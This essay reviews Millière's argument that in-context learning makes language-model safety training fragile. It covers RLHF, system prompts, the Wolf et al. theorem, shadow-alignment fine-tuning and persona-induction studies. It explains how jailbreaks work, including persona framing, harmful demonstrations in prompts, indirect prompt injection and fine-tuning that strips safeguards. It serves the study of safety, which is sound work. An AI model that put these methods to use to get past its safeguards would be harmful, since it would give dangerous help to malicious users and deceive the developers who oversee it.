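# Millière's "The Alignment Problem in Context": in-context learning and the fragility of language model alignment

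## Language models in 2023: learning from prompts and training for safety

Large language models are neural networks that generate text. Companies offer them to the public as general-purpose assistants, and before release they train them to refuse certain requests, such as requests for instructions to build a weapon. But users keep finding prompts that get the models to comply. In *The Alignment Problem in Context*, published in November 2023, the philosopher Raphaël Millière attributed this to the models' ability to pick up tasks from the text users give them. That ability makes the models useful, but Millière argued that it also lets users undo the safety training.

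Millière deliberately defines alignment by behaviour alone, so a model is aligned if its output follows a chosen set of norms. This leaves open whether a model could have moral values, which might require beliefs, desires or self-awareness. Following the philosopher Iason Gabriel, he splits the alignment problem into the normative question of which values a system's behaviour should follow and the technical question of how to make it follow them. His paper addresses the technical question. As for the normative one, he thinks a few broad norms of speech that most people would accept are enough to work with, because a chatbot only produces speech, and nobody has to discover the best possible set of human values first.

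### Next-token prediction and base models

Developers build a language model in stages, and most of its abilities seem to come from the first, pre-training. Software cuts a huge body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network receives a sequence $t_1, t_2, \dots, t_i$ and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training compares this prediction with the token that actually follows, $t_{i+1}$, and adjusts the network's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so as to reduce the error. The usual measure of error is

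$$-\log p(t_{i+1} \mid t_1, \dots, t_i),$$

which is small when the network gave the actual token a high probability. A model that has had only this training is a base model.

The formula contains no term for truth or safety. It gives a smaller penalty to a false sentence that people often write than to a true one that they rarely write. *GPT-4*, OpenAI's March 2023 announcement of the model, describes training text that includes right and wrong solutions to mathematics problems, strong and weak reasoning, and a great variety of ideologies. All of it counts equally as text to predict. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, call the objective misaligned because predicting web pages is a different aim from following a user's instructions safely.

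Millière notes that the original GPT-3, given a bare factual question, often repeated the question or produced variations on it. Base models also readily make up facts, because a bare question gives little indication of whether the text they are continuing is a reference work or fiction. A base model given the title of a manual for making something dangerous will tend to write the manual, as accurately as its training data allow.

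Base models do sometimes refuse, though. *Base LLMs refuse too*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, reports that three small base models refused 48% of 100 harmful instructions on average, against 90% for the chat versions of the same models. Training data may partly explain this. Two of the three models date from after the release of ChatGPT, when its refusals had spread across the web, and commenters pointed out that makers of recent "base" models filter their data or mix in examples of instruction-following. But the third, LLaMA 1 7B, was trained on older text and still refused about half the requests, often by saying bluntly that it did not understand or was not able to help. The simplest explanation is that the prompts presented each instruction as addressed to an assistant, and assistants in written text do sometimes refuse. One commenter guessed that a base model would predict far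 fewer scruples from a "henchman". So base models have some tendency to refuse, but it depends on how the prompt frames the exchange and is far from reliable.

### In-context learning

Before GPT-3, getting good results on a task such as summarisation generally required fine-tuning, which meant training the model further on a dataset for that task, typically with thousands of labelled examples or more. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) showed that GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion parameters, could do many such tasks from a description or a few examples in the prompt. They called this in-context learning.

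Millière sets it out formally. A task maps inputs $x$ to outputs $y$ by some true function, $y = f(x)$. The user writes $K$ worked examples, followed by a new input:

$$(x_1, y_1), (x_2, y_2), \dots, (x_K, y_K), x$$

The model has to infer an approximation $\hat{f}$ of the true mapping from the examples, and then apply it to the new input to get $\hat{y} = \hat{f}(x)$. Millière illustrates this with translation from English to French. The prompt pairs "The cat is on the mat" with "Le chat est sur le tapis" and "I love music" with "J'aime la musique", then ends with "The farmer grows vegetables" and an arrow. A capable model continues with "Le fermier cultive des légumes". Here $K$ is 2, and the pairs alone specify the task, since the prompt never includes the word "translate". The model performs the task by producing a likely continuation of the whole prompt, as it always does.

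Researchers call this few-shot prompting. A prompt that contains only an instruction, such as a request to translate a sentence, is zero-shot. Adding examples improves performance. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly from an instruction alone, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with as many as would fit in the prompt. Brown and colleagues also found that larger models often benefited more from examples. Base models are weaker without examples, which is inconvenient because few users want to write a dozen of them before asking for something.

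The model's parameters change during pre-training but stay fixed while it reads a prompt, so whatever it picks up from the French examples lasts only as long as those examples remain in its input. The next user gets the same network. It is debatable whether this should be called "learning". Brown and colleagues left open whether the model acquires a new task from the prompt or recognises one it encountered in training, and the mechanism is still in dispute. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) avoids the issue by defining in-context learning as the ability to perform a new task, or to get better at a familiar one, using information in the prompt and without updating the parameters.

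The context window, the largest amount of text a model can take in at once, limits the amount of such information. GPT-3's context window was 2,048 tokens, enough for about 10 to 100 examples. By 2023, the standard version of GPT-4 could take in 8,192 tokens, a restricted version 32,768 (about 50 pages), and Anthropic's Claude 2 up to 100,000.

### Helpful, honest and harmless

To turn a base model into a product, a developer first has to decide how it should behave. By 2023 researchers had largely converged on the criteria in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, a 2021 paper by Askell, Bai and colleagues from the AI company Anthropic. The paper defines an aligned AI as helpful, honest and harmless. A helpful assistant makes a real attempt at the task, asks for details it lacks and redirects ill-informed requests. An honest assistant gives accurate information, including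 about its own abilities, and is calibrated, so that it is right 80% of the time when it expresses 80% confidence. A harmless assistant avoids offensive or discriminatory output, politely refuses to aid a dangerous act, and ideally recognises such a request in disguise.

Askell and colleagues admitted that the criteria are partly subjective and that they conflict. When someone asks for help with a harmful plan, for example, a model can't be both helpful and harmless. The natural remedy is to rank harmlessness first, but Millière thinks this ranking is much easier to state than to build into a model.

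### Training for the norms

The main method in 2023 was reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which Millière describes in four stages. Developers begin by collecting prompts that might draw bad behaviour from the model. They then have the model write several responses to each prompt and pay crowdworkers to compare them against the norms. Since people cannot score every response the model will produce in training, the comparisons serve to train a second network, the reward model, which learns to give any response a numerical score. For one comparison the usual loss is

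$$-\log \sigma\big(r(y^{+}) - r(y^{-})\big),$$

where $r(y^{+})$ and $r(y^{-})$ are the scores of the preferred and the rejected response and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss is small when the preferred response scores well above the other. In the last stage the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters towards higher scores. Developers can then gather fresh comparisons on the improved model and go round again.

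Instruction tuning is simpler. The developer assembles pairs of instructions and good responses, written by people or by another model, and continues next-token training on them. Many developers used it as a first step before RLHF. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used both methods to make InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3. Forty contractors supplied demonstrations and rankings, and the training used about 13,000 prompts for the demonstrations, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. Evaluators preferred the responses of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had over a hundred times as many. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 was given a few-shot prompt. Fine-tuning thus largely corrected the zero-shot weakness of base models. The safety gains were less consistent, as InstructGPT produced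 about 25% fewer toxic outputs when prompted to be respectful but showed no significant improvement on two tests of social bias.

Ouyang and colleagues also acknowledged that they had aligned the model with the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers, rather than with "human values" more broadly. Even if the technical method works, the normative question of whose values a model should be aligned with remains open.

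RLHF seems to change how a model behaves more than what it knows. OpenAI reported that it did not improve GPT-4's exam results, and lowered them unless developers took care to prevent it. It made GPT-4 much better at rejecting popular falsehoods, but made the model's confidence a less accurate guide to whether it was right. GPT-4 also responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, a drop OpenAI credited to its safety measures as a whole. Millière describes fine-tuning as narrowing a model's responses to sensitive prompts by moving nearly all the probability onto a small range of acceptable answers, hence ChatGPT's familiar stock apologies. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), a sequel to *A General Language Assistant* from the same group, raised an early concern that the techniques might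 make models aligned only "on the surface".

### System prompts

The other strategy leaves the model's parameters unchanged and uses a system prompt, a set of instructions that the developer or operator places before the user's text, usually hidden from the user. It might tell the model to give only safe and uncontroversial answers, and it may include sample exchanges. Its great advantage is that developers can change it quickly. In early 2023 a *New York Times* journalist described a two-hour conversation in which Microsoft's Bing Chat, which ran on a version of GPT-4, professed love for him and a desire for destruction. Without retraining the model, Microsoft added lines to the system prompt forbidding accusatory replies and discussion of sentience, and according to Millière the chatbot's behaviour became much more acceptable.

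A system prompt works through in-context learning. It is more text in the model's input, and it shapes the output in the same way as the French examples. Such text can help base models avoid harmful behaviour without any safety training. Askell and colleagues gave their models a 4,600-word prompt of 14 invented conversations with a well-behaved assistant. None of the conversations showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request, yet the models often avoided harmful behaviour. In a follow-up test reported in the comments on *Base LLMs refuse too*, Pythia 12B, an openly documented base model, refused 13% of harmful requests in a plain question-and-answer format. With a short system prompt describing a helpful and polite AI assistant, it refused all of them, though many of the refusals were claims of incompetence.

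But the user's text enters the same context window, and the model draws on it in the same way. Anwar and colleagues list the lack of robust privilege levels within a model's input among the field's open problems. OpenAI said in its GPT-4 announcement that system messages, which developers could write themselves, were the easiest way to get around the model's limits.

### What has changed since

Developers have added much to these methods since 2023. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes direct preference optimisation, which does without a reward model and trains directly on the human comparisons. It also describes reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, where the reward comes from a checkable result, such as a correct answer or a program that passes its tests. This is now the dominant way to build reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

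Safety work has also moved to earlier stages of training, partly out of worry that safety training at the end changes models only superficially. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) adds synthetic documents to the pre-training data and reports better alignment with little loss of general ability. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) proposes inserting reflections on safety into the pre-training text at regular intervals, on the grounds that a model can put together unsafe behaviour even from entirely safe material. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) places safety examples in a stage between pre-training and fine-tuning. The large companies have also started earlier. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes alignment improvements from the composition of the pre-training data through to grading in reinforcement learning, along with new training against jailbreaks. Older methods remain in use. Anthropic's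 June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 describes fine-tuning towards the values in a written constitution, and the company still pays crowdworkers to choose between responses.

### Jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a user's prompt that gets a model to do something its safety training taught it to refuse. Millière mostly uses the term "prompt injection", which can be confusing because it also covers instructions that a third party plants in a web page or document for the model to read. That kind of attack is called indirect prompt injection, and the user may be its victim.

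Jailbreaks are a kind of adversarial attack, an input designed to make a machine learning system fail. The best-known examples come from image recognition, where a change to the pixels too slight for a person to see can make a system misclassify a picture. Text has no equivalent of these invisible changes, so attackers have to work with words. Some write their prompts by hand. Others search for them using optimisation algorithms or a second language model, and some prompts found this way work on several models.

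Millière grants that fine-tuning and system prompts work well in ordinary use, and that chatbots with both rarely produce clearly harmful responses. His verdict that these methods fail therefore depends on counting resistance to hostile users as part of alignment. Anwar and colleagues, by contrast, define a safe system as one unlikely to contribute to unplanned harm. They exclude intentional harm from the definition and treat jailbreaks as a security threat. Millière uses the stricter standard because anyone can use these models, including people with bad intentions, and an attacker can keep trying. If each jailbreak attempt has an independent 1% chance of working, the chance of at least one success in 300 attempts is about 95%.

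## The 2023 argument: why useful models are hard to align

Millière notes that attackers in 2023 did not always need many attempts, because some automated attacks succeeded fairly often even against GPT-4. His paper tries to explain why jailbreaks work at all, and then uses the explanation to judge whether developers can ever stop them. He doesn't number his steps, but the core of the argument comes to this:

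1. Jailbreaks exploit in-context learning.
2. In-context learning acts like temporary fine-tuning on the contents of the prompt.
3. Fine-tuning can undo safety training.
4. So a prompt can undo safety training too, for as long as it stays in the context window.
5. In-context learning is a large part of what makes language models useful, so developers can't remove it without making the models much less useful.
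6. Therefore it is hard to make a language model resist jailbreaks without making it much less useful.

Millière adds that attackers can play a model's norms off against each other, but the steps above do not depend on this.

### What fine-tuning can undo

The evidence for step 3 is strong. In *Shadow Alignment*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) further trained each of eight openly available chat models, from five organisations, on 100 pairs of forbidden questions and compliant answers. This took at most an hour on one graphics processor. They then asked 200 harmful questions from three categories absent from the training pairs. The original models answered between 0% and 25.5% of these, and the altered models answered between 98.0% and 99.5%. (Millière gives the figure as "over 99%", which is true of three of the eight.) Meta had used about 100,000 examples to make one of the models, Llama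 2 13B Chat, safe, but after training on 50 pairs it answered 93% of the harmful questions.

The altered models kept nearly all their general ability. Although the training pairs were all single exchanges in English, the models also complied in Chinese and French and in conversations of several turns. A hundred English examples can't have taught a model much about crime, let alone in French. The model probably had the relevant knowledge already, and safety training had only made it unlikely to use that knowledge.

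Millière cites a 2023 study by Kotha and colleagues for the same idea. They found that fine-tuning skews which task a model infers from its prompt but does not erase the abilities it acquired in pre-training, which in-context learning can recover. On this view, a safety-trained model given a dangerous question infers that its task is to decline politely, and a jailbreak gets it to infer a different task.

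But Yang and colleagues changed the models' weights (their parameters), which a user typing into a chatbot can't do. Millière needs step 2 to extend their result to prompts. For that step, he relies on research suggesting that a transformer, the type of network behind these models, can carry out something like the optimisation used in training while processing a prompt. He grants that most of this research concerns toy models and makes simplifying assumptions.

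Millière also has more direct evidence for prompts that contain examples. Wei, Wang and Wang reported in 2023 that a few demonstrations of harmful answers in a prompt were enough to make a model answer new harmful requests. This supports step 4 without the analogy to fine-tuning, which is needed only to explain the result. The analogy is also loose, because Yang and colleagues trained on their 100 examples 15 or 25 times, depending on the model's size, and could adjust every parameter, whereas a prompt adjusts none. If a handful of demonstrations in a prompt can do what took dozens of examples in training, the two processes may be less alike than step 2 suggests.

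### Prompts without examples

Many jailbreaks just describe a fictional scene, or tell the model that it is a character to whom the usual rules do not apply. They contain no question-and-answer pairs to learn from, so it isn't obvious how they could resemble fine-tuning, and Millière is more tentative about them.

Millière suggests that models learn personas in pre-training. To predict text by many kinds of writer, a model has to learn which habits go together, such as how a chemist or a troll writes and what each is willing to discuss. A few words that evoke one of these characters may then lead the model to adopt all of that character's habits, including its attitude to dangerous questions. Millière cites several 2023 studies in which researchers told models to adopt different personas. The choice of persona reliably changed how well the models reasoned, how truthful they were and how toxic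 their output was.

In Millière's terms, the description of a character selects an objective that the model optimises internally and that quickly leads back to unsafe behaviour. The persona studies do not show that this happens inside the model. Their results fit equally well with a simpler explanation, that the model recognises a familiar type of speaker and continues in that voice. A defender would have the same problem under either explanation.

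### A theorem about prompts

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, turned the idea of personas into mathematics. They assume that every sentence has a behaviour score between −1 (very bad) and +1 (very good), and they treat a model as a mixture of two sources of text:

$$P = \alpha P_{-} + (1-\alpha) P_{+}$$

Here $P_{-}$ is a badly behaved component, $P_{+}$ is a well-behaved one, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the bad one before the model has read anything. Safety training makes $\alpha$ small. A prompt $s$ shifts the weights, because text that is more typical of one component counts as evidence for it. After the prompt, the odds of the bad component against the good one are

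$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} \times \frac{P_{-}(s)}{P_{+}(s)}.$$

Suppose that the bad component has a weight of 1 in 1,000, and that an attacker writes lines that are each twice as likely under the bad component as under the good one. The odds in favor of the bad component start at 1 to 999 and double with every line, so after ten lines they are 1,024 to 999, slightly better than even. If the developer improves the safety training until the weight is 1 in 1,000,000, the attacker needs 20 lines to get better than even odds. Making the bad component a thousand times rarer therefore forces the attacker to write only ten more lines. This is why Millière, citing Wolf and colleagues, says that better alignment only means attackers need longer prompts.

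The theorem generalises the example. It guarantees that some prompt of

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\alpha} + \ln\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \ln 4\right)$$

sentences will bring the expected score of the model's next sentence below $\gamma + \epsilon$. The number $\gamma$ is negative and measures how bad the bad component is, $\epsilon$ is a margin that can be as small as one likes, and $\beta$ measures how far each sentence of bad text favours the bad component. In the example $\beta$ is $\ln 2$, about 0.69. With a margin of 0.1 the formula gives about 15 lines for the first model and 25 for the second. These are more than 10 and 20 because the bad component now has to dominate, not just draw level.

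How much this proves depends on the assumptions. Any model can be split into two components on paper, so that step is harmless. The theorem also requires the bad component to have a weight above zero and to keep behaving badly on average whatever the prompt. And the two components must stay distinguishable, so that the hundredth line of bad text is still evidence for the bad component in the way the first was. The worked example assumes this by having every line double the odds. If instead each line had half the effect of the one before (a factor of 2, then the square root of 2, and so on), the odds would never rise above 4 to 999, however long the prompt. The attacker also has to find the right lines, and the proof takes them from the bad component, which no real attacker can inspect.

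In a revision that postdates Millière's paper, Wolf and colleagues tried to get around this last difficulty with a stand-in. They fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B Chat to express disagreeable attitudes and used its output to prompt the ordinary version, which began behaving badly after about three sentences. From experiments of this kind they estimate $\ln(1/\alpha)$ at 18 to 30, which means a weight between about 1 in 66 million and 1 in 10 trillion. This weight is tiny, but they also estimate $\beta$ at 5 to 20, so one sentence multiplies the odds by at least 148. These figures are rough because the fine-tuned copy is not a true component of the original. They also tested only attitudes, such as disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, and it may be much easier to get a model to sound unpleasant than to get it to give dangerous instructions.

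In the theory, a system prompt doesn't prevent the attack either. The prompt that is guaranteed to work only has to grow in proportion to the length of the system prompt. In the experiment, a default system prompt delayed the change by about one sentence. Conversations favour the defender somewhat, because each refusal stays in the context window and counts as evidence for the good component.

One experimental result complicates Millière's summary. The estimate of $\beta$ was about five times higher for the chat model than for its base model. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that RLHF makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to distinguish from good behaviour, and therefore easier to elicit. If so, safety training has opposing effects on the length of the prompt needed to elicit bad behaviour, and better alignment might not require longer prompts. However, they note that a limit on prompt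 length could in theory protect a model whose bad component is rare enough.

### Longer windows, images and agents

Developers were rapidly lengthening context windows, and Millière predicted that this would make jailbreaks easier. A longer window allows a more detailed system prompt, but it also lets an attacker include more text and hide a harmful request among harmless ones. Yang and colleagues took their training pairs from a set that averaged roughly 180 words a pair, so 100 of them would total about 18,000 words. That would have exceeded the context window of the standard GPT-4 of 2023 but fit within Claude 2's.

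*Polynomial Regression as a Task for Understanding In-context Learning* (2024) reports the predicted pattern in a harmless setting. The researchers fine-tuned a small transformer to cap its numerical answers at a threshold, then gave it prompts full of uncapped examples. The more examples the prompt contained, the more often the model exceeded the cap. A model that only does arithmetic has no personas or values, so this is some evidence that the effect of prompt length does not depend on them.

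Millière expected models that accept images to be vulnerable in new ways, since an attacker can put instructions in a picture. He expected the same of language agents, programs that use a language model to plan and act with some independence. An agent that browses the web can be attacked through indirect prompt injection as well as by its own user.

Millière also argues that withholding a model's weights is unlikely to prevent malicious use, and may matter less as context windows grow. OpenAI and other companies decline to publish the weights of their best models, citing safety, and some people want governments to regulate such releases. Millière points out that an attacker who can undo safety training with a prompt needs only an API, the interface through which companies sell access to models they keep on their own machines.

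The first half of this is right if the rest of the argument is, but withholding weights can still do a lot of good even if it doesn't prevent all misuse. Someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model removes its safeguards permanently and in private, and no company can take the model back. An attacker who uses an API has to get past the safeguards in each new conversation, while the company can keep records, block accounts and patch the weakness. Millière's most alarming case also involves fine-tuning. In a 2023 study by Gopal and colleagues, a model produced nearly all the key information needed to reconstruct the 1918 influenza virus after fine-tuning had removed its safeguards.

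### Misuse or misalignment?

One might object that a jailbroken model is doing exactly what its user wants. On this view, if the user is malicious, the fault is the user's, and it is a mistake to call the misuse a failure of alignment.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2023), in *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe*, distinguish a catastrophe in which people lose control of an AI system from one that people bring about deliberately with its help, and they set the second kind aside. They argue that language agents make the first kind about ten times less likely, because such agents take their goals in ordinary language and keep their plans in text that people can read. They call a system fully aligned if it has an acceptably low probability of seeking power. A chatbot that gives a criminal dangerous instructions may still be fully aligned by that definition.

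By Millière's stricter standard, a model that can be jailbroken is not aligned. This is partly a dispute about a word, since the vulnerability and the harm are the same under either definition. But the definition affects what jailbreaks are evidence of. If alignment means not seeking power, Millière's argument gives little direct reason to expect AI systems to escape human control.

Indirect prompt injection is harder to dismiss as misuse, because the agent's own user may have done nothing wrong. A commenter on the Alignment Forum version of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's paper raised a related concern. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had worried about attacks on the underlying model in a similar design and had proposed demanding defences, but the commenter saw no comparable discussion for language agents.

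A separate exchange, not a response to Millière, concerns whether alignment makes misuse worse. In *Language Agents and Malevolent Design*, Yum (2024) accepts that language agents may be easy to align and argues that this is the danger, because terrorists and rogue states could then align them with their own aims. Yum rejects the reply that developers could train models to refuse such people, partly because jailbreaks get around refusals so easily. Yum uses "aligned" to mean obedient to whoever is in charge, whereas Millière would count an agent that obeys a terrorist as a failure of alignment.

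Kirk-Giannini replies in *Is Alignment Unsafe?* that many of the harms Yum lists, such as surveillance, would come with better AI whether or not anyone solved alignment, and that the list leaves out the catastrophe alignment is meant to prevent. To show that alignment does more harm than good, Yum would need to argue that it increases the risk from malicious users more than it reduces the risk from out-of-control AI. That seems a fair demand, and Yum's examples of harmless malfunctions, such as a mistranslated name, don't meet it. But Kirk-Giannini agrees that there may be hard trade-offs between the two risks. Training models to refuse harmful requests is one way to ease those trade-offs, so it matters in practice whether such training holds up.

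### Hard, or intrinsically hard?

Millière states his conclusion more strongly in the PDF's abstract than in the one listed online. In the PDF, he calls the alignment problem "intrinsically difficult" to solve without severely undermining the models' capabilities, whereas online he writes that it "may be".

The weaker wording fits the evidence better. The failures of 2023 show that RLHF and system prompts, as developers then used them, did not stop jailbreaks. Millière extends the claim to all future methods by arguing that if jailbreaks work through in-context learning, any method that leaves in-context learning intact also leaves models vulnerable. But step 5 only rules out removing in-context learning entirely. The conclusion also needs the premise that developers can't keep most of it while blocking its effect on a narrow class of requests. A model could in principle learn French translation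 from two examples and still refuse to learn bomb-making from two hundred. Millière gives reasons to think this is difficult, chiefly that users need models to follow arbitrary instructions and that the harmful abilities survive fine-tuning. He doesn't show that it must make models much less useful. Anwar and colleagues say that researchers poorly understand the trade-off between safety and performance, and ask which parts of it are fundamental.

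Some defences also fall outside the argument. A developer can keep dangerous material out of the pre-training data, which leaves less for a prompt to recover, or use a second system to check the model's answers and block the bad ones. Wolf and colleagues prove that choosing the best of several answers only slightly lengthens the required prompt, but that method always returns one of the answers, whereas a filter can return nothing. They take their theorem as a reason to develop methods that control a model's internal workings while it runs.

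A proof that prompts can get a model to do anything would come closer to supporting the stronger wording. Anwar and colleagues cite Millière for the claim that jailbreaking may be impossible to prevent if some prompt can always get a model to do any task. They then review the mathematics. In 2024 Petrov and colleagues showed that a fairly small transformer with fixed parameters can approximate any continuous function, given the right prompt. So models that no safety training could secure are possible at a realistic size. But Petrov and colleagues set their model's parameters by hand, and the prompts it needed were unrealistically long. Nobody knew whether ordinary training produces such models.

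Anwar and colleagues also cite Millière for the more modest point that in-context learning makes the safety of language models harder to assure because researchers do not understand how it works. This point does not depend on the analogy with fine-tuning or the claim about intrinsic difficulty. Two searches by title found no paper devoted to rebutting Millière's, though they would miss papers that dispute the argument in passing.

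## Tests of the in-context explanation, 2023 to 2026

In 2023, most of the evidence for Millière's second step, that a prompt acts on a model like temporary fine-tuning, came from experiments with toy models. Researchers have since compared the two processes in a real language model and proposed a different account of what examples in a prompt do. They have also tried to train a model to resist harmful examples while still learning from useful ones, which tests the trade-off in his conclusion.

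### One step of gradient descent

Training adjusts a network's parameters by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes the small change that would reduce the error fastest. In the research that Millière cites for step 2, a transformer does something equivalent with its parameters fixed. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) describes a simple version of this.

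Suppose the task is to predict $y$ from $x$ by multiplying $x$ by a weight $w$. The squared error on $N$ examples is

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(w x_i - y_i)^2.$$

One step of gradient descent with step size $\eta$ changes $w$ by $-\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i (w x_i - y_i)x_i$. If $w$ starts at zero, the prediction for a new input $x$ after that step is

$$\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,(x_i \cdot x).$$

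With the examples 1→2 and 2→4, the query 3 and a step size of 0.4, the prediction is 0.2 × (2×1×3 + 4×2×3) = 0.2 × 30 = 6, which is correct if the rule is doubling. The step size has to suit the task, since one of 0.2 would have given 3.

An attention layer, the part of a transformer that draws on earlier text, can compute the same sum. It scores each earlier token by multiplying that token's "key" by a "query" from the current token, then adds up the earlier tokens' "values" in proportion to their scores. If the keys are the $x_i$, the values are the $y_i$ and the query is $x$, the layer produces the sum above, up to a constant factor. It arrives at 6 without changing any parameter. Von Oswald and colleagues used "linear" attention, which omits the softmax function that standard attention uses to rescale the scores.

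This shows only that suitable parameters exist. But when von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on random problems of this kind, its predictions nearly matched those of one gradient step whose size had been tuned to the problems during training. They conjectured that language models learn in context by similar means, though they expected their findings to explain only a limited part of a complex process. Millière calls this kind of internal process mesa-optimisation.

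### The comparison in a real language model

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, objected that these layers are trained only on regression problems in the same format as the test, whereas a language model acquires in-context learning as a by-product of training to predict ordinary text. The hand-built parameters would also require some matrices in a model the size of LLaMA-7B to be more than 99.99% zeros, and the actual matrices are far less sparse.

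They then compared the two processes in LLaMA-7B itself, on four tasks such as sorting news stories by topic. They either put up to eight examples in the prompt or fine-tuned the model on the same examples and left them out of the prompt. The two methods changed the model's output differently. The ten most likely next tokens overlapped less between the prompted and fine-tuned models than when the model was prompted with the same examples in two different orders. Prompting was also more accurate in most cases. On the news stories, fine-tuning gave 42% accuracy with eight examples and needed 512 to reach 69%.

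The order of the examples also clearly affected the prompted model, whereas plain gradient descent is unaffected by order because it averages over all the examples. Some variants of gradient descent depend on order, but much less than the prompted model did.

The overlap result is weaker evidence than it looks, because most pairs of fine-tuned versions of the model also overlapped little, even though they differed only in learning rate and length of training. The prompted model might therefore have disagreed with the fine-tuned one even if prompting were a kind of fine-tuning. Shen and colleagues also couldn't test every subset of parameters that a hidden gradient descent might act on, and they concluded that the equivalence remains an open hypothesis.

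But in-context learning seems to differ from gradient descent even on linear problems, where the theory should fit best. In *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2025) altered prompts to force a particular output. These attacks transferred poorly between transformers and gradient descent, which suggests that the two work differently. Johannes von Oswald also co-wrote the paper that proposed the equivalence.

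Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) prove in *Learning without training* that the equivalence is exact in one sense. For essentially any prompt, some change to a layer's weights would give the same output with the prompt removed. Suppose a layer multiplies its input by 3, and a prompt raises that input from 2 to 4 and so the output from 6 to 12. Without the prompt, raising the weight from 3 to 6 would also give 12. The theorem holds for any network, even an untrained one with random weights, and the required change differs from token to token. Dherin and colleagues acknowledge that the gradient-descent form of their updates follows from simple algebra, but they also report that the updates track real fine-tuning on linear problems. The theorem would also hold for a model that ignored harmful examples (the change would be zero), so it can't explain why real models follow them.

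If step 2 fails, most of Millière's argument still holds, because Wei, Wang and Wang's demonstrations support step 4 directly. But Yang and colleagues' fine-tuning results would then provide little evidence about what 100 pairs in a prompt can do. The mechanism also matters for Millière's claim that the problem is intrinsic, because it affects which defences could work.

### Examples as evidence

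Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, offer a rival account, which they first posted in November 2025. On their view, a model already has a stock of concepts and personas from pre-training, and each example in the prompt is evidence about which of them applies. Wolf and colleagues' theorem treats prompts in a similar way, but Bigelow and colleagues fitted their formula to a model's actual behaviour. After $N$ examples, the log odds that the model adopts a persona are

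$$b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}.$$

Here $b$ is the starting point, which is well below zero for a persona that training has suppressed, $\gamma$ is the strength of the evidence, and $\alpha$ makes later examples count for less. With invented values of $b = -6$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the probability of the persona is 2% after 4 examples, 12% after 16, 50% after 36 and 88% after 64. A tester who stopped at 4 examples would think the model safe. Discounting later examples does not keep the persona improbable, because the total evidence still grows without limit as long as $\alpha$ is below 1.

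The main experiments used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and five personas: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. The prompts contained up to 128 questions about whether the speaker would make a given statement, each answered yes or no as the persona would. The formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's behaviour on held-out data and 0.97 with the points at which the persona took over.

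These figures are impressive, but the held-out data came from the same personas as the fitted data. The two sets differed only in the strength of activation steering, a second intervention in which the researchers pushed the model's internal state towards the persona. Bigelow and colleagues can therefore predict a sudden change in a persona they have already measured, but they have not shown that they could do so for a new persona or a much larger model.

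*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) looks for the same shift in a model's internal state, which it describes as a mixture of three personas with weights that sum to one. By the end of a series of statements from one persona, that persona's weight averaged 0.96. These results don't rule out an internal optimisation process, but the belief account predicts the behaviour without assuming one.

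The account also fits Millière's hypothesis about personas, that a few words evoking a character bring out the character's other habits. Berczi, Kim and colleagues tested something close to this in a February 2026 LessWrong post, *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalization*. They gave Llama 3.3 70B harmless, non-political facts about Hitler, such as his birthplace and favourite music, as questions and answers. With about six facts in the prompt, the model identified itself as Hitler half the time, and the rise followed Bigelow and colleagues' curve. Its alignment score on five unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, fell from about 92 out of 100 to about 53. On a broader set of 38 questions, the score fell less, from about 91 to 74, and GPT-4.1 was more resistant.

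So the model adopted the character's attitudes along with his biography. Lists of German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names produced essentially no change of persona, probably because they do not suggest a familiar character. However, the test questions included no requests for dangerous help, so the study does not show that a model with such a persona would provide it.

Berczi and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the biographical facts and then filled its prompt with the answers of an ordinary AI assistant. After two passes through the training data, these answers recovered 68% of the lost alignment, but after five passes they recovered only 14%. Prompts and training seem to affect the same thing here, but after enough training, the prompts they tried largely failed to displace the persona. They did not test whether this also holds for the assistant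 persona. If it does, more thorough safety training could make that persona harder to dislodge.

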